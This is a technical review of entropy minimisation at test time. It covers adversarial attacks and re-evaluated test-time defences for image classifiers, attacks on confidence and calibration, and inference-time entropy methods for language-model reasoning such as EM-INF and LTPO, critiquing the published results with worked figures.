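The entropy-lowering stage favours whichever class already has the larger logit. In the cat photograph example, suppose an attack has moved the gap (the cat logit minus the dog logit) to −6. Raising the entropy moves the gap towards zero. Lowering the entropy again leads back to dog if the gap is still negative, say −0.5, and to cat if the gap has become positive.

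REAL's steps have a fixed size, so a step that raises the entropy can overshoot and take the image across the boundary. The cat side is a plausible place to land because the attacked image started close to a correctly classified one. But neither effect depends on evidence that the animal is a cat.

The auxiliary loss can provide such evidence, and it works best when the prediction is undecided. At a gap of −0.5, the weighted entropy term pushes towards dog with a strength of only about 0.027. If moving towards cat lowers the auxiliary loss faster than that, the combined step goes towards cat. Raising the entropy first therefore gives the auxiliary task more influence over the result.

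The most confident errors are hard to correct in stage one because the entropy gradient almost vanishes there. At a gap of −6, the weighted entropy term has a strength of about 0.004. The weights were meant to have the most effect on strong attacks, but β₁ cannot exceed 0.25, which is too small to make up for the vanishing gradient. The auxiliary loss may have to provide most of the early correction.

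Ma, Fu and colleagues assume that images with a low auxiliary loss tend to be classified correctly, because classification and the auxiliary task share an encoder. This assumption is plausible for label consistency. An attack designed for the upright image may work less well on a rotated copy, so the copy's prediction can contain information about the original class. However, the predictions for the two images can agree on the wrong class.

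The ablations on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 support a large role for the auxiliary task:

| Components | Clean, reconstruction | Worst case, reconstruction | Clean, label consistency | Worst case, label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 0.0% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| Entropy stages only | 41.7% | 19.2% | 44.7% | 21.0% |
| Auxiliary loss only | 78.1% | 17.3% | 84.1% | 51.0% |
| Auxiliary loss and entropy stages | 77.1% | 12.6% | 84.2% | 54.4% |
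| Stopping rules added | 67.2% | 31.8% | 77.8% | 58.1% |
| Entropy-based weights added | 67.8% | 31.5% | 78.8% | 58.3% |

Without an auxiliary loss, the entropy stages recovered some attacked images but roughly halved accuracy on clean ones. Adding them to an auxiliary loss helped when that loss was label consistency and hurt when it was reconstruction. The entropy-based weights made almost no difference to the worst case.

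The stopping rules made the largest difference with reconstruction, but they also allow more rounds and favour a changed label. The ablation has no version with the auxiliary loss and these rules but without the entropy stages, so it can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the entropy stages. A test with a third auxiliary task is more informative because it used only one round and no initial check. In that test, the entropy stages raised worst-case accuracy from 16.0% to 29.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 64.9%. The entropy stages can therefore improve worst-case accuracy, but the auxiliary task has to supply the information about the right class.

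### Attacks adapted to REAL

The results so far come from attackers who did not take REAL into account. Ma, Fu and colleagues also tried an attack that raises the classification loss while keeping the auxiliary loss low and the entropy high. Increasing the weight on entropy made the attack stronger at first, but too much weight made it weaker because the attack's objectives began to conflict. They report that REAL still restored much of the accuracy.

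A more demanding test used BPDA, which approximates gradients through the steps of a defence that an attacker cannot differentiate directly. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 with label consistency were:

| Defence | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 17.2% |
| SOAP | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| SOAP with REAL | 18.7% | 20.5% |

REAL improved on SOAP by 15.1 and 9.2 points, but SOAP did worse than no defence, and REAL gained only 3.3 points over no defence on WideResNet. REAL's 18.7% on ResNet-18 is also far below its worst-case 58.3% against attackers who didn't account for it.

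Even these figures may be too high. Ordinary PGD reduced an undefended WideResNet to 0.0% accuracy in the main experiments, while this attack left it at 17.2%, which suggests the attack could have been stronger. Defences also often have lower accuracy in independent re-tests than their designers reported.

### Changing the confidence but not the label

An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing any predicted label. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack makes correct predictions less certain and wrong ones more certain. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack.

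They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds. A ranking with no information about correctness would score about the same as the overall error rate. These are results on ImageNet for an attacker without access to the network's internals:

| Classifier and confidence score | Overall error | Average error among accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
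| ResNet-50, top probability | 24.0% | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet-50s, average top probability | 22.4% | 6.4% | 38.1% |
| MobileNetV2, top probability | 28.2% | 9.0% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, entropy over 30 dropout passes | 28.2% | 9.5% | 27.5% |

For both ResNet-50 systems, wrong predictions tended to have higher confidence than correct ones. Averaging over dropout passes helped a little, but ranking predictions by entropy was still barely better than ranking them at random. When the attacker had full access to an EfficientNet, almost all of the model's 20% most confident predictions were wrong.

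This attack needs the true labels, or a good guess at them, to decide which way to push each prediction. Other attacks push every prediction the same way and need no labels. In a system that refers uncertain cases to people, raising uncertainty sends reviewers many unnecessary cases, while lowering it gets doubtful cases accepted without review (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*).

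In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) attacked the confidence of a ResNet that classified 88.1% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. They could lower its average confidence from 91.6% to 46.5%, or raise it to 99.6%, without changing its accuracy. When they lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones, the expected calibration error rose from 0.052 to 0.606. Lowering confidence generally took fewer queries to the network than raising it. Detectors built for ordinary attacks also did worse against these attacks. One detector's AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.90 against an ordinary attack to 0.54, close to chance, against the version that lowers confidence.

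*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) found it easier to raise the entropy of familiar handwritten digits than to lower that of unfamiliar images from a different dataset. A filter that keeps the lowest-entropy images depends on the difference in entropy between these two groups, which a strong enough attack still nearly removed.

### What this means for an entropy threshold

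Suppose a system accepts every prediction with entropy below 0.5. An attacker can move an image's entropy within some range without exceeding the attack's size limit. Ledda and colleagues call this range the *uncertainty span*. If the whole range lies on one side of 0.5, the attacker can't change whether the system accepts the image. For example, an attacker can't get an image rejected if its entropy is 0.05 and its range is 0.01 to 0.20. The system would also accept an unattacked image with an entropy of 0.30, but if its range is 0.10 to 0.90, an attacker can get it rejected.

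A threshold chosen on clean labelled images does not account for these ranges. Its measured error rate, such as the 2.05% in Gogulapati's test, may not hold once an attacker can move predictions across the threshold. A stricter threshold may not help, because the attack can give wrong predictions the lowest entropies.

Ledda and colleagues argue, with supporting tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, that *adversarial training*, which trains a network on attacked images, narrows the uncertainty span. Galil and El-Yaniv, however, found that standard adversarial training gave little protection against their attack. Both findings can be right, because adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident. Their predictions may therefore have more similar entropies, so that a smaller change is enough to reorder them.

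The same weakness affects test-time updates that use entropy to choose images, such as SAR and EATA. In REAL, an attacker can make a correct prediction uncertain enough that its entropy exceeds the threshold for starting an update. REAL would then try to correct a prediction that was already right.

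## Do defences that raise confidence withstand an attacker who knows them?

REAL first makes the prediction for an attacked image less certain, then makes it certain again. Simpler defences skip the first stage and raise the network's confidence in whatever it already predicts. Their designers reported large gains in robust accuracy, but most of them disappeared in 2021 and 2022, when other researchers ran attacks better suited to defences that update at test time.

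### The anti-adversary layer

An attack usually works by lowering the network's confidence in the true class. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed doing the reverse just before classification. Their anti-adversary layer takes the label ŷ that the network predicts for an image x, changes the pixels to raise the probability of that label, and classifies the changed image x + γ, where

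γ = argmin_ζ −log p_ŷ(x + ζ)

In practice the layer takes two steps, each moving every pixel by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel can therefore move by 0.3, almost ten times the attacker's usual limit of 8/255 (about 0.031).

This loss, −log p_ŷ, and the entropy both reach zero when the predicted class has all the probability. A gradient descent step taken directly on the logits raises only the predicted class's logit if it minimizes this loss, but can raise the logits of several probable classes if it minimizes the entropy.

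The layer needs no retraining and hardly affects accuracy on clean images. Alfarra and colleagues also prove a theorem about SimBA, an attack that tries small random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. If the layer steps back along the attacker's direction and undoes half of each change, SimBA needs about twice as many queries, and if it undoes the whole change, SimBA fails. But the real layer has no access to the attacker's direction, and the cancellation works only while the predicted label is correct. After the label has changed, the layer pushes towards the wrong class.

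The main test used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. On CIFAR-10, the layer raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 60.5% to 79.2%. Four other networks gained 18.6 to 20.7 points.

Alfarra and colleagues concede that any image that fools the original network also fools the defended network, which adds their layer, because the layer starts from the original network's label. They call an attacker who exploits this the "least realistic" case, and describe the original network's robust accuracy as a lower bound for the defended network's. Their argument gives an upper bound instead, because the defended network fails on at least the same images.

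### The same boundary with a flatter loss

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) mainly argue in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that a layer that raises a network's confidence in its own predictions cannot make the network fundamentally more robust, because it doesn't move the decision boundary.

A step on the pixels can change the predicted label, as an entropy update can. But once the predicted class has a probability above 0.5, a step that raises that probability further cannot change the label. Croce and colleagues found that label changes were rare and disappeared when the layer took smaller steps.

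What the layer does change is the loss that attacks follow. Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with only the classes cat and dog, and let the gap be the cat logit minus the dog logit. Suppose that the layer adds 10 to a positive gap and subtracts 10 from a negative one:

| Gap without the layer | Predicted label | Loss without the layer | Loss with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cat | 0.127 | 0.000006 |
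| 1 | Cat | 0.313 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | Cat | 0.644 | 0.00004 |
| −0.1 | Dog | 0.744 | 10.1 |

Reducing the gap from 2 to 1 raises the loss by 0.19 without the layer but by only 0.00001 with it. Attacks that use the loss to choose a direction therefore get almost no signal, and rounding can erase even that. The label still changes at a gap of zero, so an attacker needs no larger a change to the input than before.

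To test this, Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels and so doesn't depend on the loss. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced robust accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. They also generated adversarial images against the network without the layer and tested both versions on them. Both scored 63.7%. That figure probably overstates the layer's robustness, because AutoAttack had already reduced the network without the layer to 60.5% in Alfarra and colleagues' own test. Inference took eight times as long with the layer.

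Alfarra and colleagues had also tried a label-only attack and measured 86.0% accuracy both with and without the layer. That is so close to the clean accuracy of 88% that the attack can hardly have worked.

### Nine defences tested again

The anti-adversary layer was one of nine test-time defences in this study. The others optimise a variety of objectives, and most of them don't use entropy. All the accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with an attack limit of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the limit is 2/255:

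| Defence | What it does at test time | Reported | Re-test | Static network | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge defence | Moves the prediction away from uniform | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| SODEF | Passes features through a stable differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
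| AID-purifier | Makes the image look clean to an attack detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | Lowers a loss that compares altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SOAP | Lowers an auxiliary loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ADP | Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| ATLD+ | Takes one step towards images that a discriminator rates as clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
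| Closed-loop control | Corrects the activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

The hedge defence, SODEF, AID-purifier and contrastive purification each weakened their static network. The losses were between 1.0 and 5.5 points, and many of the tests used only 1,000 images, so the smallest losses could be noise. The evidence is stronger that none of the five defences built on a robust network improved it.

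The other four started from networks with little or no robustness. ADP gained the most, but at 33.7% it was far less robust than the adversarially trained networks in the same table, which need no optimisation at test time. REAL extends SOAP and ADP, and a later evaluation in the REAL paper gave almost the same result for SOAP.

Part of the overestimation came from how AutoAttack, which was built for static networks, produces its images. When it fails to fool a network, it returns the original image, and when it succeeds, it stops without making the error more confident. Several teams ran it on a robust static network and passed the resulting images to their defence, so many of their "attacked" images were clean. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues instead used APGD, an improved version of PGD, and kept the images with the highest loss, whether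 or not they had fooled the static network. SODEF's accuracy on these images was 52.2%.

### What the hedge defence optimises

The hedge defence resembles entropy minimisation, but its objective is different. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) search within a fixed distance of the received image for an image x″ that maximises

Σ_c −log p_c(x″)

This is the log loss summed over all C classes, as if the defence were attacking every class at once. It equals C · KL(u‖p) + C log C, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, u is the uniform distribution and p is the prediction, so the hedge defence maximises KL(u‖p). Entropy minimisation maximises the reverse divergence, KL(p‖u), which equals log C − H(p).

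The order affects the gradient. A step on the hedge objective changes each logit in proportion to Cp_j − 1. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, this gives +1.00, −0.27 and −0.73, compared with +0.28, −0.14 and −0.14 for a step that reduces entropy. The hedge step lowers the least probable class's logit the most, and it doesn't vanish as the prediction approaches certainty.

Applied directly to the logits, the hedge push would leave the top class unchanged, just as the entropy push does, so any correction has to come from the layers between pixels and logits. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the true class's score change slowly as the pixels change, while the scores of wrong classes stay steep. A step that attacks every class should then do the most damage to the wrong ones. Their measurements support this, since the true class usually had the flatter score when the defence corrected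 a prediction and the steeper score when it spoiled one.

They reported that accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.7% on the strongest network they tested, using AutoAttack images computed on the static network. The gain fell to 2.5 points when they counted an image as correct only if it was classified correctly under all nine of their attacks. On a different network, an informed attack lowered the defence's gain from 3.2 points to 2.6.

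That informed attack didn't account for the random starting point of each search. Croce and colleagues averaged over several starting points, attacked a shorter version of the defence, and tested the resulting images on the full version. With the hedge defence, one of three networks became 2.0 points less robust, one stayed the same and one gained 0.2 points.

### Closed-loop control of activations

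Closed-loop control changes a classifier's activations instead of the image's pixels. It adds an offset to the activations after each layer, and for each image it chooses the offsets by gradient descent to reduce reconstruction error, not entropy. Reconstruction error is the difference between the activations and a copy that has been compressed to fewer dimensions and then expanded back. The idea is that an attack pushes activations away from the region where ordinary ones lie, and that the offsets can bring them back.

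The designers reported about 50% robust accuracy at the smaller attack limit of 2/255, but they had computed the attacked images without the offsets. They considered an informed attack infeasible because the attacker would have to force the offsets to zero and compute gradients through the whole optimisation. Croce and colleagues reject both reasons, because the network can still be wrong when the offsets are not zero and an approximate gradient is enough for an attack.

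They first repeated the original test and got 34.5% accuracy instead of 50%, possibly because of settings that the designers hadn't documented. An attack that treated the final offsets as constants then reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and APGD with the same approximation reduced it to 5.6%. So an update can make activations look ordinary by its own measure without restoring the correct class.

### Dent: entropy minimisation against attacks

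*Fighting Gradients with Gradients* by Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) provides the most direct test of entropy minimisation as a defence. Its method, Dent, makes the same kind of update as Tent, but takes up to 40 steps on each batch and restores the original parameters before the next. For networks without adversarial training, Dent can also learn how much to blur the input. A second version, dent+, gives each image its own scales and shifts and adds a loss term that keeps the batch's average prediction spread across classes.

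On one adversarially trained network, Wang and colleagues measured 59.5% robust accuracy without adaptation, 74.7% with dent and 82.3% with dent+. They attribute the gains to the defence changing the network after the attacker has computed a perturbation for it.

An attacker who knows Dent can run its update in advance, which weakens the protection Dent gets from updating after the attacker has chosen the input. Dent has no randomness and resets after each batch, so the network and its update together are one fixed function of the batch.

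Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested dent+ on seven adversarially trained networks. These are their results for the network above:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack, run directly on dent+ | 80.1% |
| AutoAttack, transferred from the static network | 61.7% |
| PGD aimed at confident errors, transferred from the static network | 58.4% |
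| AutoAttack on the static network, no defence | 57.3% |

Across the seven networks, dent+ ended up between 0.6 points less robust and 2.4 points more robust than the static network.

The transferred PGD attack didn't need to run Dent's update, only to produce errors with high confidence. This may work because an entropy update barely changes a confident error, whereas an image just past the decision boundary can easily return to the correct side when the network changes.

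### What a sound test requires

In a sound test, the attacker knows the update and plans for it. Planning is hardest when the defence changes the network's weights, because the network then depends on the images the attacker submits. Chen and colleagues alternate between running the defender's update on attacked images and searching for new images that fool all the updated networks so far. One defence they tested fine-tunes the network on training examples similar to each test image. With an ordinary base network, its accuracy was 94.2% under transferred AutoAttack and 8.0% under this procedure.

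An attack that fools only the latest updated network can be too weak to test a defence properly. Another of their defences retrains the network from scratch with the attacked images as unlabelled data. It kept 54.0% accuracy when each round of the attack targeted one network, but only 5.5% when the attack targeted all the earlier networks together.

An informed attack can also fail because its gradients are poor, and that failure is easy to mistake for a good defence. When Wu and colleagues first built the hedge defence into each step of an attack, robust accuracy rose above 80%. More knowledge should never leave an attacker worse off, so such a result suggests that the attack is faulty. Label-only attacks and adversarial images made against the static network help catch these cases, because neither needs gradients through the defence.

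An attacker facing a random defence should average gradients over many runs, because an attack fitted to one random draw may fail on the next. ADP adds noise to every image, so Croce and colleagues averaged over 200 runs and measured 33.7% accuracy under attack. Fixing the random seed also shows how much the randomness contributes. For contrastive purification, fixing it lowered the measured accuracy from 58.4% to 56.4%.

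Every evaluation should compare the defence with a strong static network, under attacks of similar strength. On images of house numbers, AID-purifier raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but a longer attack reduced it to 25.0%. Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training reaches more than 40% without purification. All these figures are only upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack can lower them further.

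One kind of test-time update held up better. Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a network for each new batch, using random choices made after the attacker had submitted the images. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.3% to 54.1% under the strongest attack they tried. The attacker could not compute the retrained network in advance, so the defender gained some advantage from acting last. But retraining for every batch takes a great deal of computation, the method doesn't rely on lowering entropy, and Chen and colleagues were testing their own proposal.

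### How one user's images can affect another's predictions

Updates to shared parameters create a further risk, because the images in a batch may come from different people. Suppose one user submits a photograph of a dog with a gap of −0.3, which the classifier labels correctly, and another user submits a photograph with a gap of 1.5. If an update can only add the same shift to both gaps, the first photograph pushes the shift down with a strength of 0.073 and the second pushes it up with a strength of 0.224. Four descent steps of size 1 on the average entropy move the dog's gap to about +0.06, so the classifier now labels the dog as a cat. The second photograph could be an ordinary picture of a cat, with no adversarial perturbation.

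Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a single image can have this much influence in a real network. They mixed one attacked image with 15 clean ones and found that Dent still improved accuracy on the attacked images. They attribute this to the clean images' already low entropy, which leaves the attacked image to determine the update almost alone. This helps correct the attacked image, but it also means that one user could largely determine the parameters applied to 15 other people's images. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the attacked images, so the effect on the clean ones is unknown.

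An image classified with high confidence adds almost nothing to the entropy gradient, but it can still affect the other images in its batch, through the batch mean and standard deviation used in the normalisation layers.

Most tests also assume that images arrive in a natural order. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who collects many images and chooses which ones to submit together, and report that this breaks Dent completely. Dent resets after each batch, so any damage is limited to that batch. With a method like Tent, which keeps its changes, a bad batch can affect everyone who uses the system afterwards.

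Separate parameters for each user would prevent this, but each set would have fewer images to learn from. Dent+ gives each image its own parameters, but this is not quite enough, because its term for the average prediction still makes each image's update depend on the rest of the batch.

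## Does lowering entropy at inference help language models?

Ulmer's recoding did not help a small recurrent language model, but researchers have since lowered entropy in much larger models, mostly on mathematics problems. A language model is a classifier whose classes are *tokens*, the words and pieces of words in its vocabulary. At each step it gives every token a probability of coming next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The Qwen2.5 models, used in most of these tests, have about 150,000 tokens, so the entropy of one prediction can reach 11.9.

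A language model can always pick the most probable token (*greedy decoding*) or pick one at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*). Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before sampling makes the choice less random.

### A certain word and a correct answer

Lower entropy can help a model that samples. Suppose a solution takes 50 tokens and the model samples the right token with probability 0.98 at each step. It gets all 50 right 36% of the time. If sharpening the distribution raises each probability to 0.998, the model gets all 50 right 90% of the time.

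But a model can be certain of the next word and still reach a wrong final answer. Suppose it starts a solution with "Factor" 60% of the time and "Substitute" 40% of the time, and that "Factor" leads to the right answer in 30% of cases and "Substitute" in 90%. Sampling gives an accuracy of 54%. Sharpening the choice of opening until "Factor" has a probability of 0.97 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.13, but it also lowers the accuracy to 32%.

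Many tokens, such as the words that introduce the answer, are also easy to predict regardless of whether the reasoning is right. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy.

Three methods keep the model's weights fixed. EM-INF (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*) sharpens the prediction of each token. Latent Thought Policy Optimization, or LTPO (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025, *Thinking on the Fly*), adjusts extra vectors placed after the question. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026, *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*) sample several versions of each reasoning step and keep the one the model is most certain about.

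| | EM-INF | LTPO | Step selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Logits of the next token | 2 to 10 vectors after the question | Which sampled step the model keeps |
| Objective | Entropy, down to a floor | Confidence at the added vectors | Average certainty over the step |
| Models | Qwen2.5 (7B, 32B), Llama 3.1 (8B) | Llama 3 (3B, 8B), Qwen (7B, 14B) | Qwen2.5 (0.5B to 3B), Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) |
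| Tasks | Maths, physics, coding | Maths, dates, common sense | Maths in English and Danish |
| Gain at similar cost | 1.2 to 2.1 points over greedy decoding on maths | 2.4 to 3.8 points over untuned vectors | Equal to or better than majority voting in several tests |

The sizes are in billions of parameters.

### EM-INF: sharpening each token

EM-INF treats the logits z for the next token as free parameters and takes 5 to 15 gradient steps to minimise

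max(H(softmax(z)), δ)

The gradient becomes zero once the entropy falls below δ, so the sharpening stops. Agarwal and colleagues found values of δ between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best. The model then samples a token from the sharpened distribution. The gradient never passes through the network, so the extra computation is negligible.

Because a descent step on the logits cannot change the top class, EM-INF has no effect on greedy decoding. It can only change how often the model samples something other than the top token. The obvious comparison is therefore with other ways of reducing randomness. One of them, adaptive temperature, divides the logits at each step by whatever number brings the entropy down to roughly half its original value, or to δ if that is higher. These are Agarwal and colleagues' average accuracies over five mathematics tests:

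| Decoding | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.1 | 44.2% | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| Greedy | 45.1% | 40.8% | 19.6% |
| Adaptive temperature | 45.3% | 43.3% | 23.1% |
| EM-INF | 46.4% | 42.0% | 21.7% |
| Majority vote over four answers | 45.4% | 40.3% | 21.1% |

All the methods except the majority vote take about the same computation. EM-INF beat greedy decoding on all three models, but adaptive temperature beat EM-INF on two of them. One test has only 83 problems and another has 90, so a single problem changes those scores by more than a point. On undergraduate physics, EM-INF had a larger lead over greedy decoding, at 3.2 to 4.3 points, and adaptive temperature had a similar lead, at 2.1 to 4.9.

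In these results, an intermediate amount of randomness seems to work better than greedy decoding. This does not fit the idea that lower entropy itself helps, because greedy decoding removes all the randomness and so should have done best.

The baseline makes EM-INF's gain harder to judge. Agarwal and colleagues give 0.1 as their default temperature. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, that temperature raises the higher probability to 0.9998, whereas EM-INF with δ = 0.3 can stop at about 0.91. If EM-INF also used a temperature of 0.1, its output should have been almost the same as greedy decoding's. If it didn't, it sampled more randomly than the baseline, and the extra randomness may have produced part of the gain. Sampling at several fixed temperatures would help separate these explanations.

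Agarwal and colleagues suggest that EM-INF has an advantage over temperature on hard problems because it can reorder the tokens below the top one. Each step lowers the logits of very improbable tokens less than those of moderately improbable ones, so a large enough step can reverse their order. But a step changes equal logits equally, so under very small steps one token's logit can approach another's but never overtake it. The reordering therefore comes from overshooting, which does not favour better tokens.

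The most prominent result is on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Qwen2.5-32B solved 10.7% of the main problems with EM-INF, compared with 4.6% under greedy decoding and 7.6% with adaptive temperature. GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, solved 9.2%. The main-problem scores are all multiples of about 1.54 points, which suggests there were 65 problems, so EM-INF would have solved seven and GPT-4o six. On the easier subproblems, EM-INF scored 27.1%, behind adaptive temperature at 28.8% and GPT-4o at 35.4%.

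### LTPO: a search for confident vectors

LTPO can change the answer even under greedy decoding, because it changes the model's input. It adds a few placeholder tokens after the question and adjusts their vectors:

1. It adds random noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to all the vectors.
2. It runs the model once over the question and the noisy vectors, and computes a reward R from the predictions at the placeholders.
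3. It moves the vectors by ηRε/σ², where η is the learning rate.

After up to 20 rounds, it takes the vectors that earned the highest reward, and the model writes its solution by greedy decoding. The reward at each placeholder is

−(1/k) Σ log p_v, summed over the k most probable tokens v

where k is usually 10. Ye and colleagues describe a higher reward as greater certainty, but this is not always true:

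| Prediction | Entropy | Reward with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 10 tokens | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.91 on one token, 0.01 on each of nine others | 0.50 | 4.15 |
| Evenly spread over 1,000 tokens | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The reward is high whenever some of the ten most probable tokens have very low probability. This happens when one token has nearly all the probability, but also when the probability is spread thinly over many tokens. Raising the reward therefore does not guarantee lower entropy.

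The gradient step may also matter little. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the noise scale σ starts at 10 and the step size η is 0.01. With a reward of 5, the first update moves each coordinate by about 0.005, while the noise moves it by about 10. If LTPO keeps the noisy vectors that earned the best reward, it is close to a random search over 20 candidates.

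To isolate the effect of the search, Ye and colleagues also ran the models with the same kind of placeholders but left their vectors untuned. The averages below cover GSM8K and two other large tests. AIME is a hard competition for school students, and its 2024 and 2025 papers have 60 problems in total:

| Model | Larger tests, untuned | Larger tests, LTPO | AIME solved, untuned | AIME solved, LTPO |
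|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.1% | 73.3% | 4 | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.8% | 70.6% | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 84.7% | 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.6% | 86.4% | 2 | 6 |

Ye and colleagues weight the five tests equally, so the 60 AIME problems account for more than half of LTPO's average gain on every model. They also tuned the settings for each test. When they used one fixed setting for Llama-3.1-8B, LTPO did slightly worse than the untuned placeholders on all three larger tests but solved two more AIME problems.

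The search takes little compute because it generates no text. LTPO took an average of 20.8 seconds per problem, compared with 41.3 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The untuned placeholders were not timed, so the exact difference in time between LTPO and that baseline is unknown. Longer reasoning improved accuracy much more than the search did. Raising Qwen3-14B's output limit from 4,096 to 64,000 tokens increased its AIME accuracy without LTPO from 10% to 75%, and LTPO then added three more correct answers.

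Outside mathematics, LTPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 64.4% to 76.4% on questions about dates, but only from 72.6% to 73.1% on common-sense questions. The baseline in both cases was ordinary reasoning, so the gains include any effect of adding the placeholders themselves.

Ye and colleagues also give a case in which the reward favoured a wrong answer. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The correct solution, 2220, had a reward of 4.78, but a solution that gave 120, which contains a 1, had a reward of 6.38. They note that a small step that raises confidence also raises expected correctness only if the gradients of the two point in broadly the same direction, and that the model cannot check this without the answer.

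### Choosing between reasoning steps

At each step of a solution, Legrand and colleagues sample 2, 4 or 8 continuations of up to 300 tokens each and keep the one with the highest *self-certainty*, without changing any logits or vectors. Self-certainty is KL(u‖p), the divergence from uniform that the hedge defence maximises for images, averaged over the tokens of the step. Unlike LTPO's reward, it covers the whole vocabulary, so it is zero for a uniform prediction.

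The method can keep a step that greedy decoding would not have produced. In the earlier example, it could choose "Substitute" if the reasoning that follows is more certain, even though "Factor" is the more probable first word.

Legrand and colleagues compared the method with greedy decoding and majority voting on 500 competition problems and on 100 school problems in English and Danish. Using a similar number of tokens, the method matched or beat majority voting in several cases. Their charts don't give exact figures, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Two samples are also a weak test of majority voting, because if the answers differ, the vote is a tie, and breaking it at random gives the same expected accuracy as a single sample.

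Selecting at every step was worse than selecting only at the start. With 16 candidates per step, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best on 100 problems when it selected only during roughly the first one to five steps. Legrand and colleagues attribute the decline with further selection to over-optimisation.

They also found that correct solutions had higher self-certainty than wrong ones from the earliest steps. This is weaker support for the method than it seems, because easy problems can produce solutions that are both certain and correct. To choose between two continuations, self-certainty has to separate good steps from bad ones within the same problem.

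### A multimodal model on corrupted images

A *multimodal* language model takes images as well as text. An encoder turns each image into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, which the model processes together with the text. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about real scenes. They applied the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C to the images at the highest severity.

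Their main experiments tried to undo the corruption without using entropy, by giving the visual tokens the same mean and variance as tokens from clean images. Corruption lowered accuracy by 8.1 to 12.3 points on average, and the better version of this correction recovered only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Corruption moves each visual token differently, so one correction for all images removes little of the damage. When they averaged each image's tokens into one vector, as many image classifiers do, the shifts were much more similar. The accuracy of a simple scene classifier trained on these averages fell from 94.5% to 57.6% under corruption, and the same kind of correction raised it to 84.0%.

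They then asked whether entropy minimisation could do better. They did not run it, but measured whether the assumption behind it holds for Qwen2.5-VL-3B:

| | Clean images | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.684 | 0.588 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.645 to 0.720 | 0.549 to 0.628 |

The error-detection AUROC was modest even on clean images. With noise, it was only slightly above 0.460 to 0.541, the range expected by chance with this many questions.

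Noise turned 168 answers from correct to wrong. On these questions, a *distractor* (a wrong option) led the correct option by 0.258 on average. Every wrong answer has a distractor in the lead, so only the size of the lead is informative, and Piórczyński and colleagues do not state its unit. If it is a difference in probability, the distractor might have had 0.55 and the correct option 0.29. If it is a difference in logits, the distractor was only about 1.3 times as probable, and a small improvement in the visual tokens could reverse the order. In both cases, lowering entropy directly on the logits keeps the distractor on top and widens its lead.

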